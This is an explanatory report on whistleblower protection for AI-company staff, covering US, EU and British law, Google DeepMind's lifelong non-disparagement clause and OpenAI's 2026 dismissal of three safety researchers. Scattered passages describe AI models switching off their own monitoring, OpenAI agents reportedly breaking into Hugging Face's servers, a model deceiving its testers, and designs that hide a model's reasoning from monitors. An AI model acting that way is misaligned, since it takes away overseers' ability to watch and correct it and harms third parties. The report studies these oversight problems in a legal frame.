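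Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), support the bill but want to change much of it. They object most strongly to its wording on failing to respond appropriately. A whistleblower would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The wording makes it hard for an engineer to know in advance whether the law protects her, because she usually cannot see everything managers have done about a danger, though a drafter might understandably want to give companies a chance to fix a problem first.

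The only legal violations the bill covers are violations of federal law. A researcher who reported that her employer had broken SB 53 would not qualify on that ground, although she might still qualify for reporting a danger.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 in one respect, because it would not forbid employers from putting intimidating clauses in contracts. An employer could not use an NDA to punish a protected report, because nobody could waive the bill's protections by signing an agreement, including an advance agreement to take disputes to private arbitration. But an employee might still believe an intimidating clause. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding a ban on such clauses, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

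A successful whistleblower could get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Double back pay may be too little for someone like Dana, the imaginary OpenAI researcher, whose unvested units were worth more than two years' salary. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity in such cases, and want the bill to mention it explicitly.

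According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending in early November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

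### The EU's rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the directive to breaches of that Act. Researchers in London rely on British law instead.

The directive covers far more people than either American law. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants and the self-employed, as well as people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower through work, and treats cancelling a contract for services as a form of retaliation.

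The EU Whistleblower Directive can also protect someone who goes to the press. The person must normally have reported to the authorities first, either directly or after reporting internally, and received no appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked companies for similar protection, including for disclosures about risks that were still legal.

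No contract can waive these rights. If a whistleblower suffers harm after a report, the employer must prove that it acted for reasons unrelated to the report. A person is not liable for disclosing a trade secret if they meet the directive's conditions and reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach.

Like section 1102.5, the directive covers only reports about breaches of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so carelessness about a serious danger may itself be a breach. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and it is less clear how far it applies to a model used only inside a San Francisco office. An American employee dismissed in California by an American company would also struggle to use a European country's employment law.

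### Four people learn the same fact

A hypothetical large frontier developer in California has an unreleased model that has repeatedly switched off its own monitoring during ordinary work. In its published framework, the company promises to stop using any model that does this until a safety team has reviewed it. Managers have kept the model running and told no one. Four people find out: a safety researcher, an engineer who works on computing costs, a data worker employed by a vendor, and a tester at an outside evaluator.

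| Person | California law today | Protected recipients | Federal bill, if passed | EU rules, if the person worked there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Attorney General, other agencies, managers, anonymous channel | Protected if managers responded inadequately to a substantial danger | Protected if the facts suggest a breach of the AI Act |
| Engineer | Section 1102.5 | Government agencies, managers | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |
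| Data worker | Section 1102.5, but only against the vendor | Government agencies, the vendor's managers | Probably not protected against the developer | Same, and the vendor is protected too |
| Outside evaluator | Section 1102.5, but only against the evaluator's own employer | Government agencies, the evaluator's managers | Not protected against the developer | Same, and the evaluator's organisation is protected too |

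The researcher has the strongest position. She could describe the danger to the Attorney General, and if the company dismissed her, she could use SB 53's favourable rules of proof. If she emailed a newspaper, neither California law would protect her.

The engineer is not a covered employee, so he has no legal right to use the anonymous channel, though the company may let him. Section 1102.5 protects him because he can point to a violation of the company's framework. If the framework had promised nothing about such a model, and managers had broken no other duty, he would have a danger to report but no violation. The researcher could still rely on SB 53 in that case if the danger were great enough.

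The data worker could report to a government agency, and her vendor could not legally dismiss her for it. In *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), the California Court of Appeal read section 1102.5 as protecting reports of wrongdoing by people other than the employer. But because the developer is not her employer, she might have no claim against it if it asked the vendor to take her off the project. Emailing the developer's safety team would also be risky, because its members have no authority over her. She may still be protected if the vendor calls her an independent contractor, since California presumes that workers are employees unless the hiring company proves otherwise.

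Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators may see a developer report results selectively or mislead a regulator, yet are not employed by it. The developer could end the evaluating organisation's access or sue the organisation under the access agreement. Gitau and colleagues would extend the federal bill to anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and let that person sue in federal court.

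Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, so all four could do that. But the reporting system does not itself protect people who report from retaliation or from a lawsuit over an NDA.

### Bills that would displace state law

Congress could also weaken SB 53, because a federal law can override ("preempt") state laws on the same subject. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

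The White House has also opposed state bills directly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have let whistleblowers sue. A White House office wrote to the state senate's majority leader to oppose the bill, which died in the senate after a state House committee had approved it without dissent.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws on model development for three years. The draft also provided for audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, so a state like California would have gained some rules while losing others.

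In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Whistleblowing is not on that list, but the clause could still weaken SB 53's whistleblower protection if it displaced the transparency rules, because employees would no longer have violations of those rules to report. It is unclear whether obligations already in force would count as "new".

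On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a "floor", allowing stricter state laws to survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported separate Senate talks on a bill that would require developers to take reasonable precautions and would block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. Their win does not make a strong federal law likely, because President Trump can veto one. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights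 on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### The trade-secret objection

The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

Companies can reasonably worry about reports to officials, since a useful report may have to include secret methods. Officials can leak those methods, their computers can be hacked, and some officials will later work for competitors. Under SB 53 the Attorney General may share a report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The employee may also be wrong about the danger, in which case the report puts the company's secrets at risk without any benefit.

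SB 53 addresses much of the concern about exposing sensitive information by limiting who can receive a report. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing them on. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary that leaves out such details. An employee can also often describe a danger without revealing how the model was built. For example, a report that a model switches off its monitoring would give a competitor very little useful information.

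The objection has more force against the EU's rules on public disclosure, because a secret can't be made secret again once it is published. The directive requires the person to believe the disclosure is necessary, but a frightened engineer may judge that badly. It still seems right to allow publication when the authorities have failed to act and the danger is serious, because otherwise the public depends entirely on the officials who ignored the report. A good rule would protect the warning but let the company sue over technical details that the warning did not need.

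Developers could also be more open about how they handle complaints without losing much, since a whistleblowing policy probably contains no trade secrets. The Information reported that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published a "Raising Concerns Policy" in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation, gives staff an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to report to government agencies. Anthropic has since published its own policy, and OpenAI then updated its policy. The Information wrote that this could push other AI companies to publish theirs.

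Much of this repeats what the law already requires. A company policy is most useful where it goes further, for example by opening the anonymous channel to engineers as well as safety researchers, or by allowing complaints about breaches of internal rules that no statute covers. It can also settle practical questions, such as who investigates a complaint about the chief executive.

Anthropic made a more unusual promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. It promised that any non-disparagement clause it used would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. SB 53 requires neither of these commitments. They would have removed the worst features of OpenAI's exit agreement, though they left the duty to protect confidential information in place.

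Employees cannot rely on a company policy as they can on a statute, because the company usually wrote it alone, can change it, and judges its own compliance. A court might treat some promises as part of the employment contract, but a whistleblower would have to sue to find out. A large developer could make its promises firmer by putting them in the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company broke them, and the company would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it.

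## Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism

Some British staff of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, signed agreements that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. After the ban became public in October 2026, the company promised not to enforce it against people who leave, and it has stopped making the ban lifelong in new contracts. It has not amended existing staff's agreements. British law overrides the ban for some kinds of criticism, but probably not for moral objections to Google's military contracts, which started the dispute.

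### What the agreements say

The Washington Post reviewed an employment contract whose ban on criticism continued after the employee left and had no expiry date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, posted the no-criticism clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote on X that it "forbids any criticism forever" and has no exemption for protected disclosures. OpenAI's exit agreement at least let former staff give information to government agencies.

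Google's clause has a firmer basis in contract law than OpenAI's exit terms did, because an employee who accepts the ban in an employment contract gets a job in return. There is also no report that Google threatened anyone's shares.

A ban on criticising Google still allows some discussion of the dangers of AI. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, publicly supported a call in September to slow AI development, and a researcher could probably have done the same without disparaging the company. The clause becomes a problem when a researcher wants to say that Google itself is being careless.

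The ban on criticism has no end date, which is hard to justify. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind's noncompete clauses keep people out of the industry for a year at most. English courts enforce a noncompete only if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs, so a company must be able to defend its length. That test probably doesn't apply to a ban on criticism, because such a ban doesn't stop anybody from working.

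### From Kirsch's disclosure to Google's statement

Kirsch says he raised the clause with Google in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed. He resigned in early October over the company's military work.

Earlier in the year, Google had signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract restricts domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Kirsch doubted that these limits meant much, because Google seemed to have no veto over particular uses and little ability to see them.

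Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. Biddle reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that she stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal in April, by combining sick leave with holiday. She also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. According to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026), her last day was 20 October, and she said in her farewell letter that she was writing in a personal capacity.

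On 21 October she told the BBC that she was "in principle" barred for life from criticising Google, but she criticised it anyway. Kirsch posted his clause the same day. Other British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same ban. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform.

A Google executive replied there on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" updated its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". Google does not appear to have announced any change to existing contracts since then, and there is no report that it has threatened to sue Liguori or Kirsch.

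### When British law overrides the clause

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure. This covers a separate confidentiality agreement like Kirsch's, whether or not the clause contains an exemption. Former workers can use the section too, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that the Act can protect a disclosure made after the job has ended.

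To count as protected, a disclosure has to pass two tests. Section 43B concerns its content. The worker must disclose information, and must reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of these:

- a criminal offence;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to anyone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
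- deliberate concealment of any of the above.

A 2025 amendment added sexual harassment. The failure can be past, present or likely, and it can happen abroad or fall under foreign law. A disclosure does not qualify if making it is a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act.

The second test depends on who receives the information.

| Recipient | Section | What the Act requires in addition to section 43B |
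|---|---|---|
| The employer | 43C | Nothing further |
| A lawyer | 43D | The worker is seeking legal advice |
| A regulator on an official list | 43F | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including the press | 43G | The worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, does not act for personal gain, acts reasonably overall, and meets one of three conditions |
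| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | 43H | The same as section 43G, but without the three conditions |

A worker meets the extra condition in section 43G if they have already told the employer or the regulator substantially the same thing, or if they reasonably expect to be punished for telling either. If no listed regulator covers the matter, a worker can also meet the condition by reasonably expecting the employer to hide or destroy the evidence.

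To decide whether going to the press was reasonable, a tribunal considers how serious the failure was and whether it was continuing. It also considers how the employer or regulator responded to any earlier report, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer.

### A legal breach reported to a regulator

Suppose a DeepMind researcher finds that a team has trained a model on hospital records without legal permission, and she reports it to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. Google could not use the lifelong ban against her, because the information tends to show a breach of a legal obligation and she has taken it to a regulator responsible for such breaches. She does not have to tell Google first. If she turns out to be wrong, the Act can still protect her as long as her belief was reasonable.

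Her position would be less secure if she had found that an unreleased model deceives the people testing it. Britain has no single AI regulator, so she might struggle to find a listed body responsible for the problem. If none were responsible, she would have to raise it with Google or meet the stricter conditions for telling an outsider.

### A public warning of danger

Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives reliable instructions for making a nerve agent. He tells his managers in June, they keep to the planned release date, and in September he gives the test results to the BBC. British law is more generous here than California's. Unlike section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, it does not require him to show that anyone broke the law, and unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of possible deaths. His June report meets one of the three conditions in section 43G.

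He would still have to show that going to the BBC was reasonable. He would probably lose if Google had retrained the model in July and shown him that the instructions no longer worked, but he would have a good case if it had ignored him. He might have been able to go straight to the BBC under section 43H by arguing that the failure was exceptionally serious, but relying on a tribunal to agree would be risky.

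A vaguer warning gets less protection. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal said that a disclosure needs enough factual content to tend to show one of the listed failures. "Google is reckless about superintelligence" probably wouldn't be enough. This is awkward for AI companies because it gives employees who want legal protection a reason to reveal the details of a test rather than just give a harsh opinion, which may breach the non-disparagement clause even if it reveals no secrets.

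In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a future breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as "more probable than not". A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe could still meet that standard, because the test in section 43B is whether someone's health or safety is likely to be *endangered*, and a 10 percent chance of mass death is already a danger. That seems the better reading, although no court appears to have applied it to AI.

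### A moral objection to military contracts

Liguori told the BBC that Google's push into military AI made her feel "ashamed to work at Google". Her remark was a judgement about deals that were already public, and it did not disclose a crime, a breach or a specific danger. The Employment Appeal Tribunal pointed out in *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2016) that people can consider conduct immoral even if it breaches no legal obligation. Section 43J would therefore probably not help Liguori if Google sued her over the remark.

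Some of Kirsch's criticism comes closer to qualifying for whistleblower protection. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, he argued that current models were "not robust enough" for military use and that Google had little ability to track what happened to them after handing them over. If he gave facts to support this, they could tend to show a danger to people's lives, which would count even if those people were outside Britain. He would also have to meet the conditions for speaking to the press. His disclosure in September would count as an earlier report only if it raised the same concerns, and the published accounts mention only his complaint about the clause.

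Evidence of an unlawful attack would be stronger still. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes a letter in which René Mayrhofer, a Google director who resigned in June, accused the US government of repeatedly breaking international law. An accusation this general would probably not be protected. A worker who could connect Google's software to a particular war crime would have a much better claim, but the evidence might be classified, and publishing it could be an offence that removes the protection.

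Employees who lose their jobs over moral objections may have other claims. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination because of a philosophical belief, which can include a serious ethical conviction such as pacifism. Booth (2026), in *UK: AI engineer files legal claim against Google*, reported that an engineer was claiming unfair dismissal after distributing flyers at DeepMind's London offices. The flyers accused Google of providing military AI to "forces committing genocide". His allegation is unproven and concerns the loss of his job rather than the lifelong ban.

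Even where section 43J does not void the clause, Google might find it hard to enforce. To win substantial damages, it would normally have to prove that one engineer's opinion had cost it money. To stop publication of an interview, it would have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win at trial, because the Human Rights Act 1998 makes courts cautious about blocking publication. But the loser of an English lawsuit usually pays much of the winner's legal bill, which could ruin an engineer who lost to Google. Many people would rather stay quiet than take that risk, and researchers have measured a similar effect with other unenforceable clauses.

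### Promising not to enforce a clause, and removing it

British law gives Google little reason to correct the wording. Section 43J makes part of the clause void but sets no fine for including it. California's SB 53, by contrast, forbids frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent the reports it protects. The lawyers who draft these clauses do face some pressure, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales has warned them that an NDA must not suggest to people that they cannot make protected disclosures.

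Staff now have different rights depending on when they signed.

| Person | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New hire | Ban on criticism remains | No ban |
| Current employee with the old clause | Ban on criticism remains | Lifelong ban in the contract, which Google promises not to enforce |
| Former employee with the old clause | Not applicable | Same as above |

The clause remains in the contract despite the promise not to enforce it. Under English law, a company's promise is normally binding only if the other side gives something in return or the company makes the promise in a deed, a formal document with stricter signing requirements. Under an exception called promissory estoppel, a court can hold the company to a promise if someone has relied on it and it would be unfair to go back on it. A former employee who gave an interview in November because of the executive's message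 would have a good defence. But Google could probably withdraw the promise for future interviews by giving reasonable notice.

The executive made the promise in an internal discussion, so people who had already left may have no copy to show a judge. NDTV quotes the spokesperson on the change for new hires but not on the promise to everyone else.

Removing the lifelong ban from new contracts gives recruits a right to criticise Google freely once they leave, without depending on the company's goodwill. It does nothing for existing employees, who know the most about the company's current models. Anyone who discovers a problem but wants to stay and help fix it is still banned from criticising Google, unless the warning counts as a protected disclosure.

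Existing staff therefore want Google to delete the clause from their contracts too, which Clubic reports would give them a clear legal guarantee. Google could easily do this by signing a single deed that releases all current and former staff from the ban after they leave, without any of them having to sign. If Google never intends to use the ban, it would lose nothing by deleting it. It has not publicly explained why it hasn't done so.

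### Internal channels

Google says it has "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns", from business ethics to misconduct, and strict policies against retaliation. It makes sense to raise concerns internally first, because a colleague can check whether an alarming result is real and a manager can fix the fault, all without revealing company secrets. Spider's Web adds that critics are not automatically impartial and may just disagree with a decision that the company is entitled to make. That justifies some scepticism towards critics, but not a contract that stops the public from hearing them.

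Employees doubt that the channels are safe or that they change much. Liguori told the BBC that people fear retaliation: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak." In April, around 600 employees signed a petition against classified military work. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned in June, wrote that Google signed such a deal after senior management had insisted it would not.

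Google can reasonably reply that listening to employees does not mean letting them choose its customers. A complaints channel is therefore a poor answer to a moral objection, since managers already know about the contract and have decided to keep it. DeepMind workers who sought union recognition in May asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which would be more useful to objectors.

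The channels should have worked better for the clause itself, because Google could have corrected it without giving up any business. Kirsch says he complained in September without success. About six weeks later, after newspapers had reported on the clause, Google announced that it had changed the terms for new hires. It has not said exactly when it made the change, so Kirsch's complaint may have had more effect than he knew.

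## OpenAI's inspection of researchers' phones in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three of the company's safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and about a week later OpenAI fired all three. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny leaking anything and say the reasons OpenAI gave them don't make sense. The dispute is mostly about private conversations with outside experts, some of which were part of the researchers' jobs, whereas staff at Google DeepMind were fighting for the right to criticise their employer in public.

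### What the researchers were working on

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can monitor what AI models are thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and reading it helps researchers notice when a model plans something it shouldn't. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

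In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

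By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR investigate and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

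### From the Astra article to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but also warned against an industry race to develop models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

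The security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Security officers examined the phones and found that some of the three had set messages in those chats to disappear after a fixed time.

About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and a week later the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. OpenAI replied the next day with a public statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full.

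### The two accounts

The researchers set out their side in posts on X and in the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI has responded in short statements, some of them quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* and in the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ).

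| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | The three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once | Balesni calls the reasons a pretext, and Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising safety concerns |
| The Astra leak | It suspected them of leaking to an outside researcher, but has not publicly accused them of being The Information's source | They were not the source, do not know who was, and had no motive because the article undermined their own work |
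| Contact with outsiders | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission and removed sensitive details |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" |
| An executive's email | The company had no problem with Wang's access itself | OpenAI told Wang it was firing her over this access, which it had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked |
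| State of the rules | The policies were clear | The company was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation |
| Explanation | There was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A researcher could truthfully deny talking to The Information and still have broken a rule about which apps to use for work. The three also say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, but people can disagree about what is confidential. Balesni removed the details he considered sensitive from his proposal, but OpenAI may have considered some of what remained confidential.

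Wang's case is the hardest to understand. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive within minutes and asked the IT department again to remove her access. Financial Express quotes her reply that "none of this was hidden". If OpenAI did not object to the access, it must have objected to something else, which it has not specified.

The researchers have given a much more detailed account than OpenAI, but they are defending their reputations and nobody has independently confirmed most of it. The disappearing messages also weaken their case, because a full record of the chats might have cleared them.

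Neither side has made public:

- the policies that OpenAI says the three violated;
- the information they allegedly mishandled, and who received it;
- the authorisation Balesni says he had, including who gave it and what it covered;
- the surviving Signal messages;
- how much of each phone the security officers read, and whether they copied anything;
- whether the researchers could have refused without losing their jobs.

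The researchers also mention a rumour inside OpenAI about a "shared board-level memo". They say nobody at the company raised it with them, so they could not respond to it.

### The tool that looks for leakers

OpenAI has reportedly used its own technology to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by The Information based on one unnamed source, the security team has a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The process has three steps:

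1. A member of the security team gives the tool a news article about the company.
2. The tool searches for files and channels that contain the published information.
3. It shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources of the leak.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever caught anyone this way, and there is no report that it used the tool in the Astra investigation.

A tool like this could save investigators weeks of comparing an article with millions of messages by hand. But it can only identify people who could have known the leaked information. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 employees could open the document behind an article and one of them leaked it. Based on access alone, each has a 0.5 percent chance of being the source. Investigators then learn that one of the 200 uses disappearing messages. If four in five leakers would use them, and one in five innocent colleagues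 would too, the chance that this person is the leaker rises to only about 2 percent.

Many OpenAI employees may be suspects when a secret leaks. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* relays an NDTV report that staff with access to the company's source code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate places with strict controls, so fewer people would be suspects if a secret like the design of Astra leaked.

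The real source might not be on the list. An engineer can hear about a design over lunch without opening a file, and a journalist may combine hints from several people, none of whom revealed the whole story.

Searching for matching text could also systematically draw suspicion to critics. A researcher who argues for months against a new design will read and write far more about it than a colleague who doesn't care, so many of the matching documents and messages will be the critic's. Evidence of access can also mislead. A log would show that Wang opened the executive's email, but not that she did so by mistake or that she told nobody else what it said.

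The reported tool reads only the company's own systems, so it could not have shown investigators what anyone wrote on Signal, which may be why they wanted the phones. If OpenAI had separate evidence that Greenblatt had passed secrets to The Information, private chats with him would be much more suspicious than disappearing messages in general. OpenAI has published no such evidence. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

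### The dismissals in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which cites The Information. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Izmailov had also been on that team before moving to reasoning research. It was unclear at the time what information OpenAI thought they had leaked.

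Aschenbrenner later claimed that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking concerns about its security to the board. His case may help explain why OpenAI has revealed so little about the 2026 dismissals, though it doesn't show that the reasons for those were also pretexts. Mowshowitz notes on his blog thezvi that, by Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI told him exactly which action had cost him his job, and that this made the company look worse. After that experience, OpenAI might say less about later dismissals even if it had a good reason for them.

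### What allowed OpenAI to ask for the phones?

No contract term or policy that allowed the phone request is publicly known. xAI's employment agreement expressly gives the company access to personal systems that have held its files, but OpenAI has not published a comparable clause. OpenAI's exit agreement, which leaked in 2024, dealt with people who were leaving. OpenAI may have a clause like xAI's, or it may have relied on the researchers to agree.

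California law lets an employer ask for relevant personal messages during a misconduct investigation, but is less clear on whether the employer may watch an employee open the account. OpenAI was investigating a specific leak, which made its request much easier to defend than a routine audit. Asking to see chats with one named person was also fairly narrow, if the security officers looked at nothing else. But an employee who unlocks a phone in front of them cannot practically stop them from noticing other conversations, which could include messages to a lawyer or a regulator.

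An independent examiner could have checked the chats with Greenblatt and reported only whether they contained the Astra secrets. The deleted messages would still have been missing, but the examiner's finding would have been more convincing than OpenAI's own assurance that it had found a breach.

### Which legal protections could apply

For each communication, the researchers' legal position depends on whether OpenAI had authorised it, whether it reported a danger or violation that the law covers, and whether it went to a recipient the law recognises for such reports.

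| Conduct | Authorised? | Covered danger or violation? | Recognised recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's and Balesni's warnings inside OpenAI about monitoring | Yes, OpenAI says it encourages such debate | Possibly | Probably, if the person had authority over them |
| Balesni's proposal, sent to Greenblatt | He says so | Possibly | No |
| Korbak's messages to METR and Greenblatt | The contact was, but Signal was not an approved channel | Possibly | No |
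| Wang's opening of the executive's email | OpenAI had given her access, which she says she had asked it to end | No, because she was not reporting anything | Not applicable |

Authorisation is the simplest defence against a claim that the researchers broke their confidentiality agreements, because such agreements forbid only disclosures the company has not allowed. If Balesni had permission to discuss the proposal and stayed within the limits of that permission, he needs no whistleblower law to justify what he sent. But he still might not get his job back. California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so even a researcher who followed every rule would need to show that OpenAI had an illegal motive, such as punishing a protected report.

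California's two whistleblower laws and the federal trade-secret immunity do not cover reports to METR or Redwood, even though OpenAI had let both organisations investigate. The researchers' internal warnings are therefore the best basis for a legal claim. All three probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since their jobs involved assessing and reducing the risks from OpenAI's models. It is less certain that they reported a danger specific enough for the law. OpenAI could argue that a design that makes bad behaviour harder to notice does not endanger anyone by itself. A report that a particular model had evaded its monitors would support a stronger claim. OpenAI has since disclosed two instances in which its models disabled monitoring systems during tasks, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but there is no indication that the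 three had reported either one. If they reported that OpenAI had violated its published safety framework, they could also rely on that report.

They would then have to show that the dismissals were connected to their warnings. The timing helps them, because OpenAI fired them while they were arguing for limits on new designs. Korbak says he had been raising concerns about monitoring for months. OpenAI could answer that it tolerates much dissent. By the researchers' own count, 394 of its employees signed a petition to slow AI development, and Korbak had posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to criticise the company. That is a reasonable point, although signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues bothers managers less than opposing a particular technique with commercial value.

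If a court found that a protected report had contributed to the dismissals, SB 53 would require OpenAI to produce strong evidence that it would have fired the researchers anyway. A lawsuit might therefore be the only way to find out what the internal investigation discovered.

### The need for trust and the fear of talking

OpenAI told CBS News that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. This is true of any team that tests unreleased models. Even Anthropic, which has been more willing to share information with the evaluator METR, bars its staff from telling METR about model architectures because it considers the risk of a leak too high.

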